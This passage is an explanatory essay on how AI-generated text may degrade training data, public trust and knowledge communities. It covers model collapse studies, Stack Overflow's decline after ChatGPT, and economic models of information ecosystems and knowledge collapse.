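Suppose 100 web pages each contain a different fact. A simple model writes 100 new pages, each copied from a random old page, and the new pages replace the old ones. Some old pages are copied more than once, so others are not copied at all. The chance that a particular fact is missing from all 100 new pages is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so on average only about 63 facts remain for the next model to learn from.

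| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts left, on average | 100 | 63 | 47 | 38 | 27 | 16 | 9 |

A lost fact cannot come back, because it is missing from every later model's training data. Rare facts disappear first. A fact that started on 10 of the 100 pages instead of one would have had only about a 3 in 100,000 chance of vanishing in the first generation.

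Real models add their own errors to what they copy and pass those errors on to the next model. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that a chain of models fitted to a simple bell-shaped distribution must drift away from it if each model learns only from the previous one's output.

Shumailov and colleagues gave the first full demonstration of model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained a new copy of the original model on its output, and repeated the process. They gave each generation the same opening passage about medieval architecture to continue, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a tenth of the original data in each round, performance declined much less.

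Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that new text does not really replace all the old text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), they compared what happens when each generation's data replaces the earlier data and when it is added to it. In a simple statistical model, error grew in proportion to the number of generations if the data was replaced. If the data accumulated, error never exceeded π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first generation's error. They saw the same contrast in experiments with small language models and with models that generate images and molecular structures.

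The 100 pages show why the damage has a limit. If the old pages stay and each generation adds 100 copies picked at random from the whole collection, no fact ever disappears. Some still become more common than others by chance, but each new batch is a smaller part of the total: a half, then a third, then a quarter. The amount it adds to the random drift, measured as variance, shrinks with the square of that fraction:

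1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 0.64

However many generations follow, the total drift stays below about 0.64 of what a single generation of full replacement causes.

Later work broadly supports both findings. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic (AI-generated) data, and reports that adding real data in each generation can reduce collapse. Researchers still disagree about how much AI text it takes to cause harm. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving further, while *The Deterministic Horizon* argues that keeping even 1 per cent real data changes the outcome.

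These two results can both be true, because real data can stop errors from growing without limit while the model may still be worse than one trained on the same amount of human text. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a large gap between the two models as model collapse, even if the gap does not grow with each generation.

AI models have kept improving while AI text has spread across the web, so there has been no general collapse. Developers also generate training data on purpose, with tools such as the one in *NeMo Data Designer* (2026). This can work well if they can check the results, for example by keeping only correct answers to mathematical problems.

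Text from the open web is harder to manage. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the known remedies require developers to control the training process, know which model produced the text or have reliable labels. Incoming text is also less varied. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-generated or AI-assisted websites were 33 per cent more similar in meaning to one another than other websites were. They consider it an open question whether a mixture of many models would degrade in the same way as a single line of models.

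### Whether the pollution outlasts its source

Shumailov and colleagues call the defects in their models irreversible. This is true when a chain of models has lost the original data, but anyone who still has the data can use it to train a new model.

Such data still exists in Common Crawl, which has archived the web since 2008 and whose older collections contain very little AI text. When Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 pages collected before 2022, it flagged only two as AI-generated. A polluted lake has no comparable reserve of its own clean water. But the older collections contain nothing about later events, so they become less useful every year as a substitute for current information.

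The share of AI text on the live web would also fall if AI publishing stopped, because people would add new pages and old ones would disappear. If human-written pages replaced a tenth of the web each year, the AI share would halve in less than seven years, a lag like that of a lake recovering slowly after nutrient inputs fall.

Filters can speed this up, but current detectors leave much of the AI text behind. Suppose someone used the main detector from the study by Visokay and colleagues to clean a collection of English pages, 33 per cent of which contained AI text. The detector would miss 27.5 per cent of the AI pages and wrongly remove 4.5 per cent of the human ones, so about 12 per cent of the remaining pages would still contain AI text. In other languages it catches only 36 per cent of AI text, so filtering would reduce the share from 17 to about 12 per cent.

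Text that people and AI write together is even harder to classify. In one set of co-written essays and scientific texts, one detector flagged 94 per cent and another flagged 34 per cent. Dolezal and colleagues consider detection reliable for now, except on very short texts, but warn that this may change as models improve.

Readers do not have to guess whether AI wrote a text if it carries a label of origin. A developer can mark AI text with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that software can recognise. Dolezal and colleagues warn that people can easily get around such marks. They suggest certifying human work instead, with cryptographic records of where a file came from and who changed it. These records could help readers identify new human work, but they cannot sort the unlabelled pages already online. They also depend on people entering honest information at the start, and *Epistemic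 Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) mentions AI-generated articles that falsely name real researchers as their authors.

False claims are harder to remove than AI text because people repeat the claims. If a researcher cites an invented finding, the new paper may be human-written, and a filter for AI text will let it through. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* cites evidence that references to nonexistent papers are becoming more common.

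A simple equation separates the cases. Let F be the number of false claims in circulation:

dF/dt = i + cF − kF

Here i is the number of new false claims that AI adds each year, c is the rate at which people copy existing ones, and k is the rate at which people correct or discard them. If AI stops adding false claims, so that i is zero, the stock of false claims still grows if copying is faster than correction. If correction is faster, the stock shrinks to nothing, though perhaps slowly. With copying at 10 per cent a year and correction at 15 per cent, it takes about 14 years to halve. Without copying, it would take less than five.

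This equation has no hysteresis, because both rates stay the same however many false claims there are. A gap between collapse and recovery could appear if false claims became so common that checkers could not keep up or gave up, because the correction rate would then fall as the number of false claims grew. Nobody has measured the copying and correction rates for AI-generated false claims across the web, so we cannot say which case applies.

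### How doubt spreads to true reports

Fakes can reduce trust in true reports without fooling anyone. If 5 per cent of reports are fake and a reader cannot tell which, the reader should be 95 per cent confident in each one. If the share of fakes rises to 30 per cent, that confidence should fall to 70 per cent, for true reports as well as fake ones.

Spotting some fakes helps but does not remove the problem. Suppose true reports look authentic 90 per cent of the time and fakes do so 60 per cent of the time. When 5 per cent of reports are fake, a report that looks authentic is true about 97 per cent of the time. When 30 per cent are fake, that figure falls to about 78 per cent.

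This kind of doubt should fade once fakes become rarer, but only if people notice, and their impressions may not match the facts. Dolezal and colleagues surveyed US adults, and most agreed that they were encountering more false information as AI content spread. But when the researchers analyzed websites, they found no significant link between the amount of AI text and the rate of false statements, although their sample covered only 33 months and could have missed a small one. They suggest that people may start to discount everything they read online, but they did not measure this.

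In one experiment, a fake video caused more doubt than false belief. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Vaccari and Chadwick showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. About one in six of those who saw a deceptive version believed it, while 35 to 37 per cent were unsure whether it was real. Among those who saw a version that revealed the trick, 27.5 per cent were unsure. People who were unsure also had less trust in news on social media.

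Labels can also cause doubt. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling headlines "AI-generated" made people rate them as less accurate, even when they were true or a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

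Warnings about misinformation have a similar drawback. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Hoes and colleagues tested common measures such as fact-checks and media literacy tips on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The measures reduced people's belief in both false and true claims.

Politicians can exploit this doubt by dismissing true stories as fake. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this tactic on more than 15,000 Americans, using real scandals. Calling a story misinformation won back some support for the politician when the evidence was a written report, but had little effect when it was video. The tactic did not lower people's general trust in the media, which suggests that doubt about one story does not automatically spread to others.

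People can still tell true news from false fairly well. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from about 194,000 participants. On average, they rated true news 1.12 standard deviations more accurate than false news, a large difference. They were also better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. Participants therefore already leaned towards too much doubt, and more warnings could make that worse.

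All of these experiments measured responses to a few items over a short time. They show that doubt can spread to true reports, but not how much doubt builds up over years.

### Whether trust comes back

Many people believe that trust is easier to lose than to regain. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) asked 103 students how 45 imaginary events would affect their trust in the managers of a nuclear power plant. Bad events lowered trust more than good events raised it. But some of the bad events were dramatic, such as an accident, while many of the good ones were routine, so the comparison was not entirely fair.

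People's existing beliefs explain part of the difference. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) repeated the test with genetically modified food in Britain. Bad news again had more effect overall. But people with strong views mostly interpreted the news to fit those views, so good news influenced those who already approved of the technology. Among people without strong views, bad news still had more effect.

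*Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) studied how trust recovers after it is broken. Participants repeatedly decided whether to trust a partner with money. After the partner had behaved selfishly, a run of trustworthy behaviour could restore their trust. If the partner had also lied to them, trust never fully recovered, even after a promise, an apology and the same run of good behaviour. This suggests that a publisher who passes off AI text as human reporting may lose more trust than one who publishes an honest mistake, though trust between two players in a game may work differently from trust in the news.

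Trust that falls faster than it rises would not, on its own, cause more than a lag. Suppose each fake a reader discovers lowers trust by five points and each report that proves true raises it by one. Trust falls when there are fewer than five true reports for every discovered fake and rises when there are more. That threshold is the same whether trust is declining or recovering, though recovery may be slow.

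Hysteresis is possible if low trust cuts people off from the evidence that would restore it. Someone who stops reading a newspaper will not notice if it becomes more reliable. If enough readers leave, the paper may also lose the income it needs to check its stories, which would make the distrust more justified.

*Polarization and tipping points* (Macy and colleagues, 2021) reports a gap of this kind in a simulation of political polarisation within a small, closely connected group such as a legislature. Each member belongs to one of two parties and has a position on each of ten issues. Members move towards the views of those they mostly agree with and away from the views of those they disagree with too much. The researchers made members less tolerant of disagreement or more loyal to their party, then reversed the change.

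Up to a certain point, the group became less polarised when conditions improved. Beyond that point, the two sides could remain far apart even after tolerance had returned to its earlier level. The researchers also tested a shared threat, such as a pandemic, that gave both parties a reason to cooperate. The threat could bring them together if polarisation was moderate, but not once it was extreme.

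The simulation shows that social influence alone can produce hysteresis, but not that trust in public information works this way. It includes neither news nor AI, and its rules for how people respond to one another are assumptions.

No experiment has exposed people to more and more fakes, then to fewer, and followed their trust in true reports throughout. Long-running surveys can't show how trust responds when fakes become less common, because the supply of AI-generated material has only risen since 2022. They do show that trust in the news can partly recover. Gallup polls found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media fell from 72 per cent in 1976 to 32 per cent in 2016, rose to 45 per cent by 2018, then fell to 28 per cent by 2025. Most of the short recovery was among Democrats after Donald Trump's election, so politics is a more likely cause than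 any improvement in the news.

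## The loss of contributors and income from public knowledge

Even readers who trust a source may stop visiting it if AI gives them the same answer faster. This matters for public knowledge, information that anyone can use and that depends on people to keep contributing to it, checking it or paying for it. A programming forum needs people to ask and answer questions, Wikipedia needs editors and donors, and most newspapers need visitors who see advertisements or buy subscriptions.

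Such losses can lead to further losses. With fewer visitors, a source gains fewer contributors and earns less. Its content becomes thinner, slower to appear and more out of date, so more of its remaining visitors turn to AI. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this cycle in which forum contributors get less help and company as others leave, so they have less reason to share what they know.

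A forum can lose many of its regulars before anyone notices. Suppose each regular has a 1 per cent chance of seeing a given question within a day and being able to answer it. With 500 regulars, more than 99 per cent of questions get an answer within a day. That share falls to 87 per cent with 200 regulars, 63 per cent with 100 and 39 per cent with 50. Losing the first 300 regulars therefore lowers the share by 13 percentage points, and losing the next 150 lowers it by another 47.

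Such a community may have a minimum viable number of contributors, below which it shrinks by itself and above which it rebuilds by itself. This threshold exists only if, below some size, worsening service drives people away faster than newcomers arrive.

### Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers ask questions and others answer them, vote on the answers and correct them. It has kept detailed public records since 2008, so researchers can follow its decline.

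Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, then to about 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites to estimate how much of the later fall was due to ChatGPT. Two were Stack Overflow's Russian-language version and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, chosen because ChatGPT was not officially available in Russia or China. The other two were Mathematics Stack Exchange and MathOverflow, which cover university and research mathematics, chosen because the free version of ChatGPT was poor at mathematics at the time.

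The researchers subtracted the change on the comparison sites from the change on Stack Overflow, which removes the effect of holidays and anything else that influenced all five sites equally. On this measure, posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15 per cent over the six months and were down about 25 per cent by the end of April 2023. The true effect was probably larger, because some people on the comparison sites were also using ChatGPT.

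Posts by first-time users fell by about 8 per cent, those by users with 1 to 100 earlier posts by about 22 per cent, and those by users with more than 100 by about 15 per cent. Experienced users cut back more on answers than on questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answering brings less recognition when fewer people visit the site. If so, a fall in visitors would lead to fewer answers, which would drive away more visitors.

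Popular programming languages such as Python and JavaScript lost more posts than niche ones, probably because ChatGPT's training data contained more examples of them. The average number of votes per post did not change, so the posts lost to ChatGPT were not just the worst ones.

Researchers disagree about the effect on newcomers. Burtch and colleagues (2024) used a different method in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* and, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, found a sharp fall in posts by new users. The disagreement matters because a community without newcomers cannot replace the regulars it loses.

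Kim and colleagues found that people who had mainly answered questions in the year before ChatGPT, only 2.2 per cent of users, wrote significantly fewer answers in the following year. People who had mainly asked questions wrote more answers than before, but these increasingly resembled ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them than before. Some of the fall and some of the rise in answers may come from how the researchers chose the groups. People selected for a year of heavy answering would probably have slowed down anyway, and some who had mostly asked questions would have started answering.

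The decline has continued. The monthly counts below are from Cornelißen (2026), *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*. The last column gives the average yearly rate of decline since the row above.

| Month | New questions | Decline per year (%) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 | – |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 | 7 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 | 77 |
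| September 2026 | 969 | 86 |

A self-reinforcing cycle would speed up the decline in this way, but so would the spread of better AI. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of surveyed developers using AI tools rose from 44 per cent in 2023 to 79 per cent in 2025. The monthly counts alone are not enough to tell the two causes apart.

The counts leave out deleted questions, so recent months' figures tend to shrink as more questions are deleted. The figure for July 2026 fell from 1,442 to 1,175. The similar figures for August (1,019) and October (on course for about 1,000) therefore may not mean that the number of questions is levelling off.

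The Citizen's *How AI decimated this Prosus company* gives Stack Overflow's revenue for the 2025 financial year as $115 million, with a trading loss of $22 million. Prosus, the investment group that owns the company, has written off 68 per cent of the price it paid. Stack Overflow now also earns income by selling its data to AI companies and a private version of its service to businesses.

In October 2026 a senior vice-president of Stack Overflow, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), rejected reports of the company's death. The executive said that the site's answers still help train and improve AI models, and that developers visit it to verify what AI tells them. In the company's latest survey, *Developer Survey 2026*, which had 30,903 responses, 64 per cent of respondents visited the site less often for simple questions.

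The business could therefore survive while the public site declines. It can earn money by selling access to old answers even if nobody writes new ones, although the old answers lose value as software changes.

### Other explanations for the decline

The number of new questions on Stack Overflow was falling long before ChatGPT. Many programmers blame the site's culture, because moderators closed questions quickly and regulars were harsh to beginners. But if the number had kept falling by 7 per cent a year, the site would still have received about 82,000 questions in September 2026. The earlier decline may have left the site more vulnerable, much as changes in the surrounding farmland left Lake Apopka vulnerable to a hurricane.

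The decline would be less worrying if the site had lost only easy or repeated questions. Duplicates can account for little of the loss, since they made up only about 3 per cent of posts. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) classified 54,600 questions about Python by difficulty. Over the three years after ChatGPT's release, the share of basic questions fell from about 33 per cent to 7 per cent, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 per cent.

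These are shares of a much smaller total, so although easy questions disappeared fastest, the site lost many hard ones too. By December 2025 it was receiving about 4 per cent as many questions as in November 2022. If Python questions fell at the same rate, only about four remained for every 100 asked before ChatGPT. Two of those four would be advanced, compared with 15 of the original 100. Han and colleagues estimate a smaller fall in volume, to about 80 per cent below the earlier trend across 30 languages, but even that would have reduced the number of advanced questions by more than a quarter.

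People may also have moved their discussions elsewhere. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) argue in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that Stack Overflow figures do not show whether knowledge has been lost or has moved to private chats and company wikis. Public discussion on GitHub, where programmers share code, does not seem to have filled the gap. *Coding Alone?* found that the amount of code developers produce there has become less closely tied to how much they take part in public review and discussion.

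Knowledge that moves into private chats is still lost to the public. A programmer who solves a problem with AI leaves no page for the next person to find, and five colleagues may each ask the same question and get slightly different answers. But recovery is easier if people still have the knowledge, because they could publish it again. People who never worked through the problem would have to learn it first.

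### Wikipedia and the news

Wikipedia has lost far less than Stack Overflow. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu et al., 2025) compared articles that resemble what ChatGPT writes on the same subject with articles that do not. Among new and popular articles, the similar ones lost more views and edits after ChatGPT's release. This method measures only the difference between the two groups, so it would miss a decline that affected all articles equally.

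The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8 per cent in a year. It attributed the fall to AI and social media, but had no comparison group to test this. It had also just improved its bot detection, after finding that many apparent readers that spring were bots. The foundation warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donations.

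AI companies also add to the Wikimedia Foundation's costs. In April 2025 the foundation reported that the bandwidth used to download images and other media had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, mostly because of bots collecting data. Bots made about 35 per cent of page views but accounted for 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic, because they request rarely viewed pages that the foundation does not store on nearby servers. A source can therefore lose readers and still have to pay more to stay online.

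Wikipedia also needs newcomers to become regular editors. In an interview study cited by Kim and colleagues, experienced editors used AI to contribute on unfamiliar topics. Newcomers' AI-assisted edits often broke the site's rules, and other editors rejected them.

News publishers lose income when they lose visits. The Pew Research Center studied the Google searches of 900 US adults in March 2025. Participants clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1 per cent of visits to pages with a summary. Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search than for others, so the summaries may not explain the whole difference.

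Visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by about a third in the year to November 2025, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat in the Reuters Institute's annual forecast for 2026. A publisher that gets 30 per cent of its visits from search would lose a tenth of its total visits from a fall of that size. That could cause a loss at a newspaper that depends on advertising and keeps less than a tenth of its income as profit. The newspaper might then employ fewer reporters, which would give its remaining readers less reason to visit.

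### A model of news, lies and lost visits

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, turn this mechanism into equations. The model follows Q, the stock of truthful information in society:

dQ/dt = I − δQ

Here I is the rate at which producers such as newspapers publish new truthful information, and δ is the rate at which old information goes out of date. Producers earn money only from visits. If λ is the share of reading time that goes to AI or other intermediaries, and everything published is true, then

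I = [(1 − λ) v/c]^(1/(ε − σ))

Here v is the value of new information to readers and c is the cost of producing it. The constant ε describes how steeply costs rise with output, and σ describes how much more time people spend reading when there is more to read.

The ratio v/c depends on how much society already knows. When it knows very little, finding out more is extremely hard. As the stock of knowledge grows, new information becomes easier to produce and more useful, so the ratio rises. Eventually there is less left to discover, and the ratio falls again. Like the recycling curve in a lake, this pattern can produce two stable states, one with plenty of information and one with none.

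For their graphs, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet chose numbers that make I equal to (1 − λ)Q³e^(−0.6Q), with δ = 0.75. The table gives the resting points for those numbers. These points illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any real news market.

| Share of reading through intermediaries (%) | Healthy stock | Minimum viable stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
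| 50 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 60 | none | none |

The healthy state disappears when AI intermediaries take just over 50 per cent of reading time. Before that point, a larger AI share shrinks the stock of public knowledge and raises the level below which it starts to collapse by itself.

If the share jumps from 20 to 60 per cent, the stock takes about 6.6 time units to fall from 6.2 to 1.5. In each unit, just over half of the old information goes out of date. The stock recovers if the share returns to 20 per cent before the stock reaches 1.5. Once the stock has fallen below 1.3, it keeps shrinking without outside funding, even if people abandon AI completely. With the share back at 20 per cent, paying for new reporting equal to about 8 per cent of the healthy level of output would be enough to restart growth from zero, and the payments could end once the stock had passed 1.5.

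The model also covers false stories, which cost less to produce than true ones. Let ω be the share of readers who can recognise a false story, and θ the cost of a false story as a fraction of the cost of a true one. If all readers value information equally, producers publish only true stories as long as ω + θ is greater than 1. Otherwise the false share of new stories is

P = 1 − [ωθ / ((1 − ω)(1 − θ))]^(1/(1 − σ))

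Suppose 60 per cent of readers can recognise false stories. If a false story costs half as much as a true one, nobody publishes false stories. If AI lowers the cost of a false story to 30 per cent of the cost of a true one, about 59 per cent of new stories are false when σ is 0.5, the value used for the graphs.

This change would reverse if false stories became expensive to produce again, because P depends only on present conditions. But false stories also take visits from true ones. In the same example, cheaper falsehoods reduce truthful reporting by 28 per cent at any given stock, which lowers the collapse threshold from about 50 to about 31 per cent of reading time. Two changes that a news market could survive separately could therefore cause it to collapse if they happened together.

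Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet assume the collapsed state rather than deriving it from data. They specify that the cost of producing information exceeds its value as the stock approaches zero, which guarantees that a society with no information stays that way. In reality, reporters can start again by interviewing people. The model also leaves out subscriptions and reputation, which could both protect good publishers. They cite a field experiment with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, in which readers who had seen how hard it is to spot AI-generated images trusted the news less but visited the newspaper about 2.5 per cent more often.

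For now, AI's mistakes help protect original sources by giving people a reason to check them. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet expect this protection to weaken as AI becomes more reliable, so a more accurate AI could do more harm to the sources it depends on. Acemoglu and colleagues similarly find that more accurate AI can reduce people's efforts to learn.

### Whether content sites have tipping points

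Vincent, Thebault-Spieker and Desprez argued in *Our AI design choices in 2024 could preclude "Powerful AI" in 2030* (February 2025) that AI could push whole "content ecosystems" past a tipping point. They said people might contribute less because AI replaces visits to sites, job losses leave people with less time to volunteer, and AI-generated material makes good contributions harder to find.

Their example uses rough numbers for an imaginary site. One visit in 100 leads to a contribution, and one contribution in 100 is especially good, so the site needs 10,000 visits for each especially good contribution. If visits halve, the number of especially good contributions also halves. If the share of visits that lead to a contribution halves too, the number falls to a quarter of its original level.

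This calculation has no tipping point, because in it a shortage of documents does not drive away more visitors. If visits returned to their old level, so would the documents. Vincent and colleagues argue by analogy with natural ecosystems that a shortage does drive visitors away, but they do not derive a threshold.

They also warned that AI itself might be weaker in 2030 than in 2024 because it would run short of good human writing. So far, AI has instead become much better at programming, even though Stack Overflow has lost about 99 per cent of its monthly questions since ChatGPT's release. The essay allowed for this, since developers might pay people for data or find better training methods.

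An AI that keeps improving without new contributions is good for its users but may be bad for the sites. If AI got worse whenever people stopped contributing, users would have a reason to return to the sites, which would limit the decline. This limit may still apply to new and unusual subjects. After ChatGPT's release, experienced answerers on Stack Overflow increasingly asked about emerging topics, and questions about rarely discussed topics have declined less than the rest.

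### Whether contributors come back

A direct test would take AI away from people who had been using it and then count their public contributions. Italy came close to this in April 2023, when its data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing blocks rose at the same time. The study did not count questions on public forums, and four weeks would be too short to rebuild a community.

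The Russian and Chinese sites in the study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues kept more of their activity while access to ChatGPT was limited. This suggests restricting AI early can protect a community. We cannot infer from this whether restricting AI later would restore one, because those sites had not yet lost their contributors.

Google closed its news service in Spain in December 2014, after a new law required it to pay publishers. Calzada and Gil (2020), in *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, found that daily visits to Spanish news sites fell by 8 to 14 per cent. Google News had been sending readers to publishers as well as competing with them. AI summaries send far fewer, so removing them might help publishers more, but the Spanish case shows that readers do not automatically return to the source when an intermediary is removed.

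A block in China provides better evidence that losing an audience drives contributors away. When the government blocked Wikipedia in October 2005, people outside mainland China could still edit the Chinese-language edition, but they lost most of their potential readers. Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, found that these editors cut their contributions by about 43 per cent on average. The Chinese Wikipedia nevertheless survived this and later blocks, and passed a million articles in 2018. It stayed above its minimum viable stock, perhaps because it kept active editors in Taiwan, Hong Kong and elsewhere.

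The English Wikipedia has also survived a large loss of active editors, from a peak of about 51,000 in 2007 to about 31,000 by 2013. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker et al., 2013) attributes much of the decline to strict rules and automated tools that drove away well-meaning newcomers. The number of editors then levelled off. If the decline had been strongly self-reinforcing, it would have continued, so Wikipedia seems to have stayed above any threshold for that kind of decline. But much of the pressure on newcomers remained, so this case does not show whether editors return once the cause of a decline is gone.

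Communities recover most easily when their core members leave together. In May 2021 the volunteers who ran Freenode, a chat network for open-source software projects, resigned in a dispute over its ownership and founded a new network, Libera Chat. Large projects including Ubuntu and Wikimedia moved there within weeks. Freenode lost its community, but the members kept their skills, contacts and reasons for talking to one another.

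Stack Overflow's contributors have mostly left one at a time, and many now get their answers from AI, so there is no obvious place for them to gather again. A successor could start with the site's old answers, because their licence lets anyone copy them. It would still need people to keep those answers up to date, as Stack Overflow's readers did by commenting when a solution stopped working in a newer version of the software.

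## How AI advice could exhaust a society's general knowledge: the economic models

A community can rebuild a forum only if its members still have something to teach one another. Accurate AI advice might take that away too, by giving people less reason to learn. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which such advice can drive a society's general knowledge towards zero, and making the AI less accurate again may not bring it back. This happens only if people cut their learning effort very sharply when the reward for it falls, and nobody has measured whether they do.

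### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge, which a whole community shares, and personal knowledge, which concerns one person's case. A doctor, for example, needs to understand diseases in general and find out what is wrong with a particular patient. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that personal knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, since a list of symptoms is no help to a doctor who doesn't understand the disease. More general knowledge therefore makes personal knowledge more valuable.

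The same effort produces both knowledge about a person's own case and general knowledge. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare fault repairs their own system and also learns something that other programmers could use. Almost all the benefit of that general lesson goes to others, so people in the model consider only their own case when they decide how hard to work, and general knowledge is a by-product.

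AI gives each person advice about their own case but, in the basic version of the model, adds nothing to general knowledge. When the advice is better, people gain less from working out their own cases, so they make less effort and the community loses the general knowledge that effort would have produced as a by-product.

Let X be the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely the community knows the current truth. In each period a new group of people makes its decisions, and the stock then changes according to

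1/X_next = 1/(X + λE) + Σ²

Here E is the group's total effort and λ is the amount of general knowledge that a unit of effort adds. The constant Σ² measures how much the world changes between periods. These changes make old knowledge less accurate, so X can never exceed 1/Σ², however hard people work.

Each person raises their effort, e, until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

e^(α − 1) = k × G(X) × g(Y)

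The left side is the added burden of a little more effort, which grows with each unit of effort because the exponent α is greater than 1. The right side is the reward for that extra effort. G(X) is the chance that a person's general judgement is close enough to the truth to be useful. Y is how precisely they know their own case from earlier knowledge, AI advice and their own effort, and g(Y) is how much a little more precision would improve their chance of being right about it. Better AI raises Y, which lowers g(Y). The constant k covers everything else.

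Effort elasticity measures how much people change their learning effort when the reward for it changes. In this model it equals 1/(α − 1). An elasticity of 5 means that a 1 per cent fall in the reward cuts effort by about 5 per cent.

### Why the critical elasticity is 4

A small stock of knowledge grows if people make more than enough effort to replace what goes out of date, and shrinks if they make less. Setting X_next equal to X gives the effort that would just maintain the stock:

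λE = Σ²X² / (1 − Σ²X)

When X is small, the denominator is close to 1, so the effort needed to maintain the stock is roughly proportional to X². If the stock halves, maintaining it takes about a quarter of the effort.

The effort people actually make also falls, because learning about one's own case brings less benefit when general knowledge is scarce. For small X, the chance G(X) is proportional to the square root of X, so solving the second equation for e gives an effort proportional to X^(ε/2), where ε is the elasticity.

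Suppose the stock halves, so that keeping it at its new level takes a quarter of the former effort. With an elasticity of 2, effort falls only to half its former level, so the stock grows back. With an elasticity of 5, effort falls to about 18 per cent, so the stock shrinks again and effort falls further. At an elasticity of 4, ε/2 equals 2, and actual effort falls at the same rate as the effort needed.

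Acemoglu and colleagues proved that this comparison determines what happens when the stock of general knowledge is close to zero. If the elasticity is below 4, knowledge regrows from any amount that survives, but if it is above 4, a sufficiently small stock shrinks towards zero. A low stock then causes further losses faster than knowledge is rebuilt, which is the same condition that keeps a lake murky.

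The number 4 depends on the model's assumptions about how knowledge ages and how effort adds to it. In an extension, Acemoglu and colleagues let each person's public contribution rise with e^β instead of e, and the critical elasticity becomes 4/β. It is 8 if β is one half, so that even a little effort contributes a good deal, and 2 if β is 2.

### Two communities compared

A cost exponent of 1.2 gives an elasticity of 5, and an exponent of 1.5 gives an elasticity of 2. The table compares two communities, one with each exponent. In both, general knowledge has a ceiling of 1 and settles at 0.90 without AI, and each person's own effort adds only a little to their knowledge of their own case. The first column shows AI accuracy as the chance that someone who makes no effort is right about their own case. The columns headed "right on both" show the long-run chance that a person is right about both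 the general question and their own case.

| Right about own case without effort (%) | Elasticity 5: healthy stock | Elasticity 5: minimum viable stock | Elasticity 5: right on both (%) | Elasticity 2: stock | Elasticity 2: right on both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 (no AI) | 0.90 | 0.002 | 45 | 0.90 | 45 |
| 71 | 0.84 | 0.006 | 45 | 0.88 | 46 |
| 73 | 0.75 | 0.016 | 44 | 0.86 | 47 |
| 75 | 0.60 | 0.043 | 42 | 0.84 | 48 |
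| 76 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 33 | 0.82 | 48 |
| 78 | none | none | 0 | 0.79 | 49 |

These figures illustrate the equations and are not estimates for any real community.

Going from no AI to AI that is 76 per cent accurate lowers the reward for effort by about 31 per cent at any given level of general knowledge. People with an elasticity of 2 then cut their effort by about half, and those with an elasticity of 5 cut it by 84 per cent.

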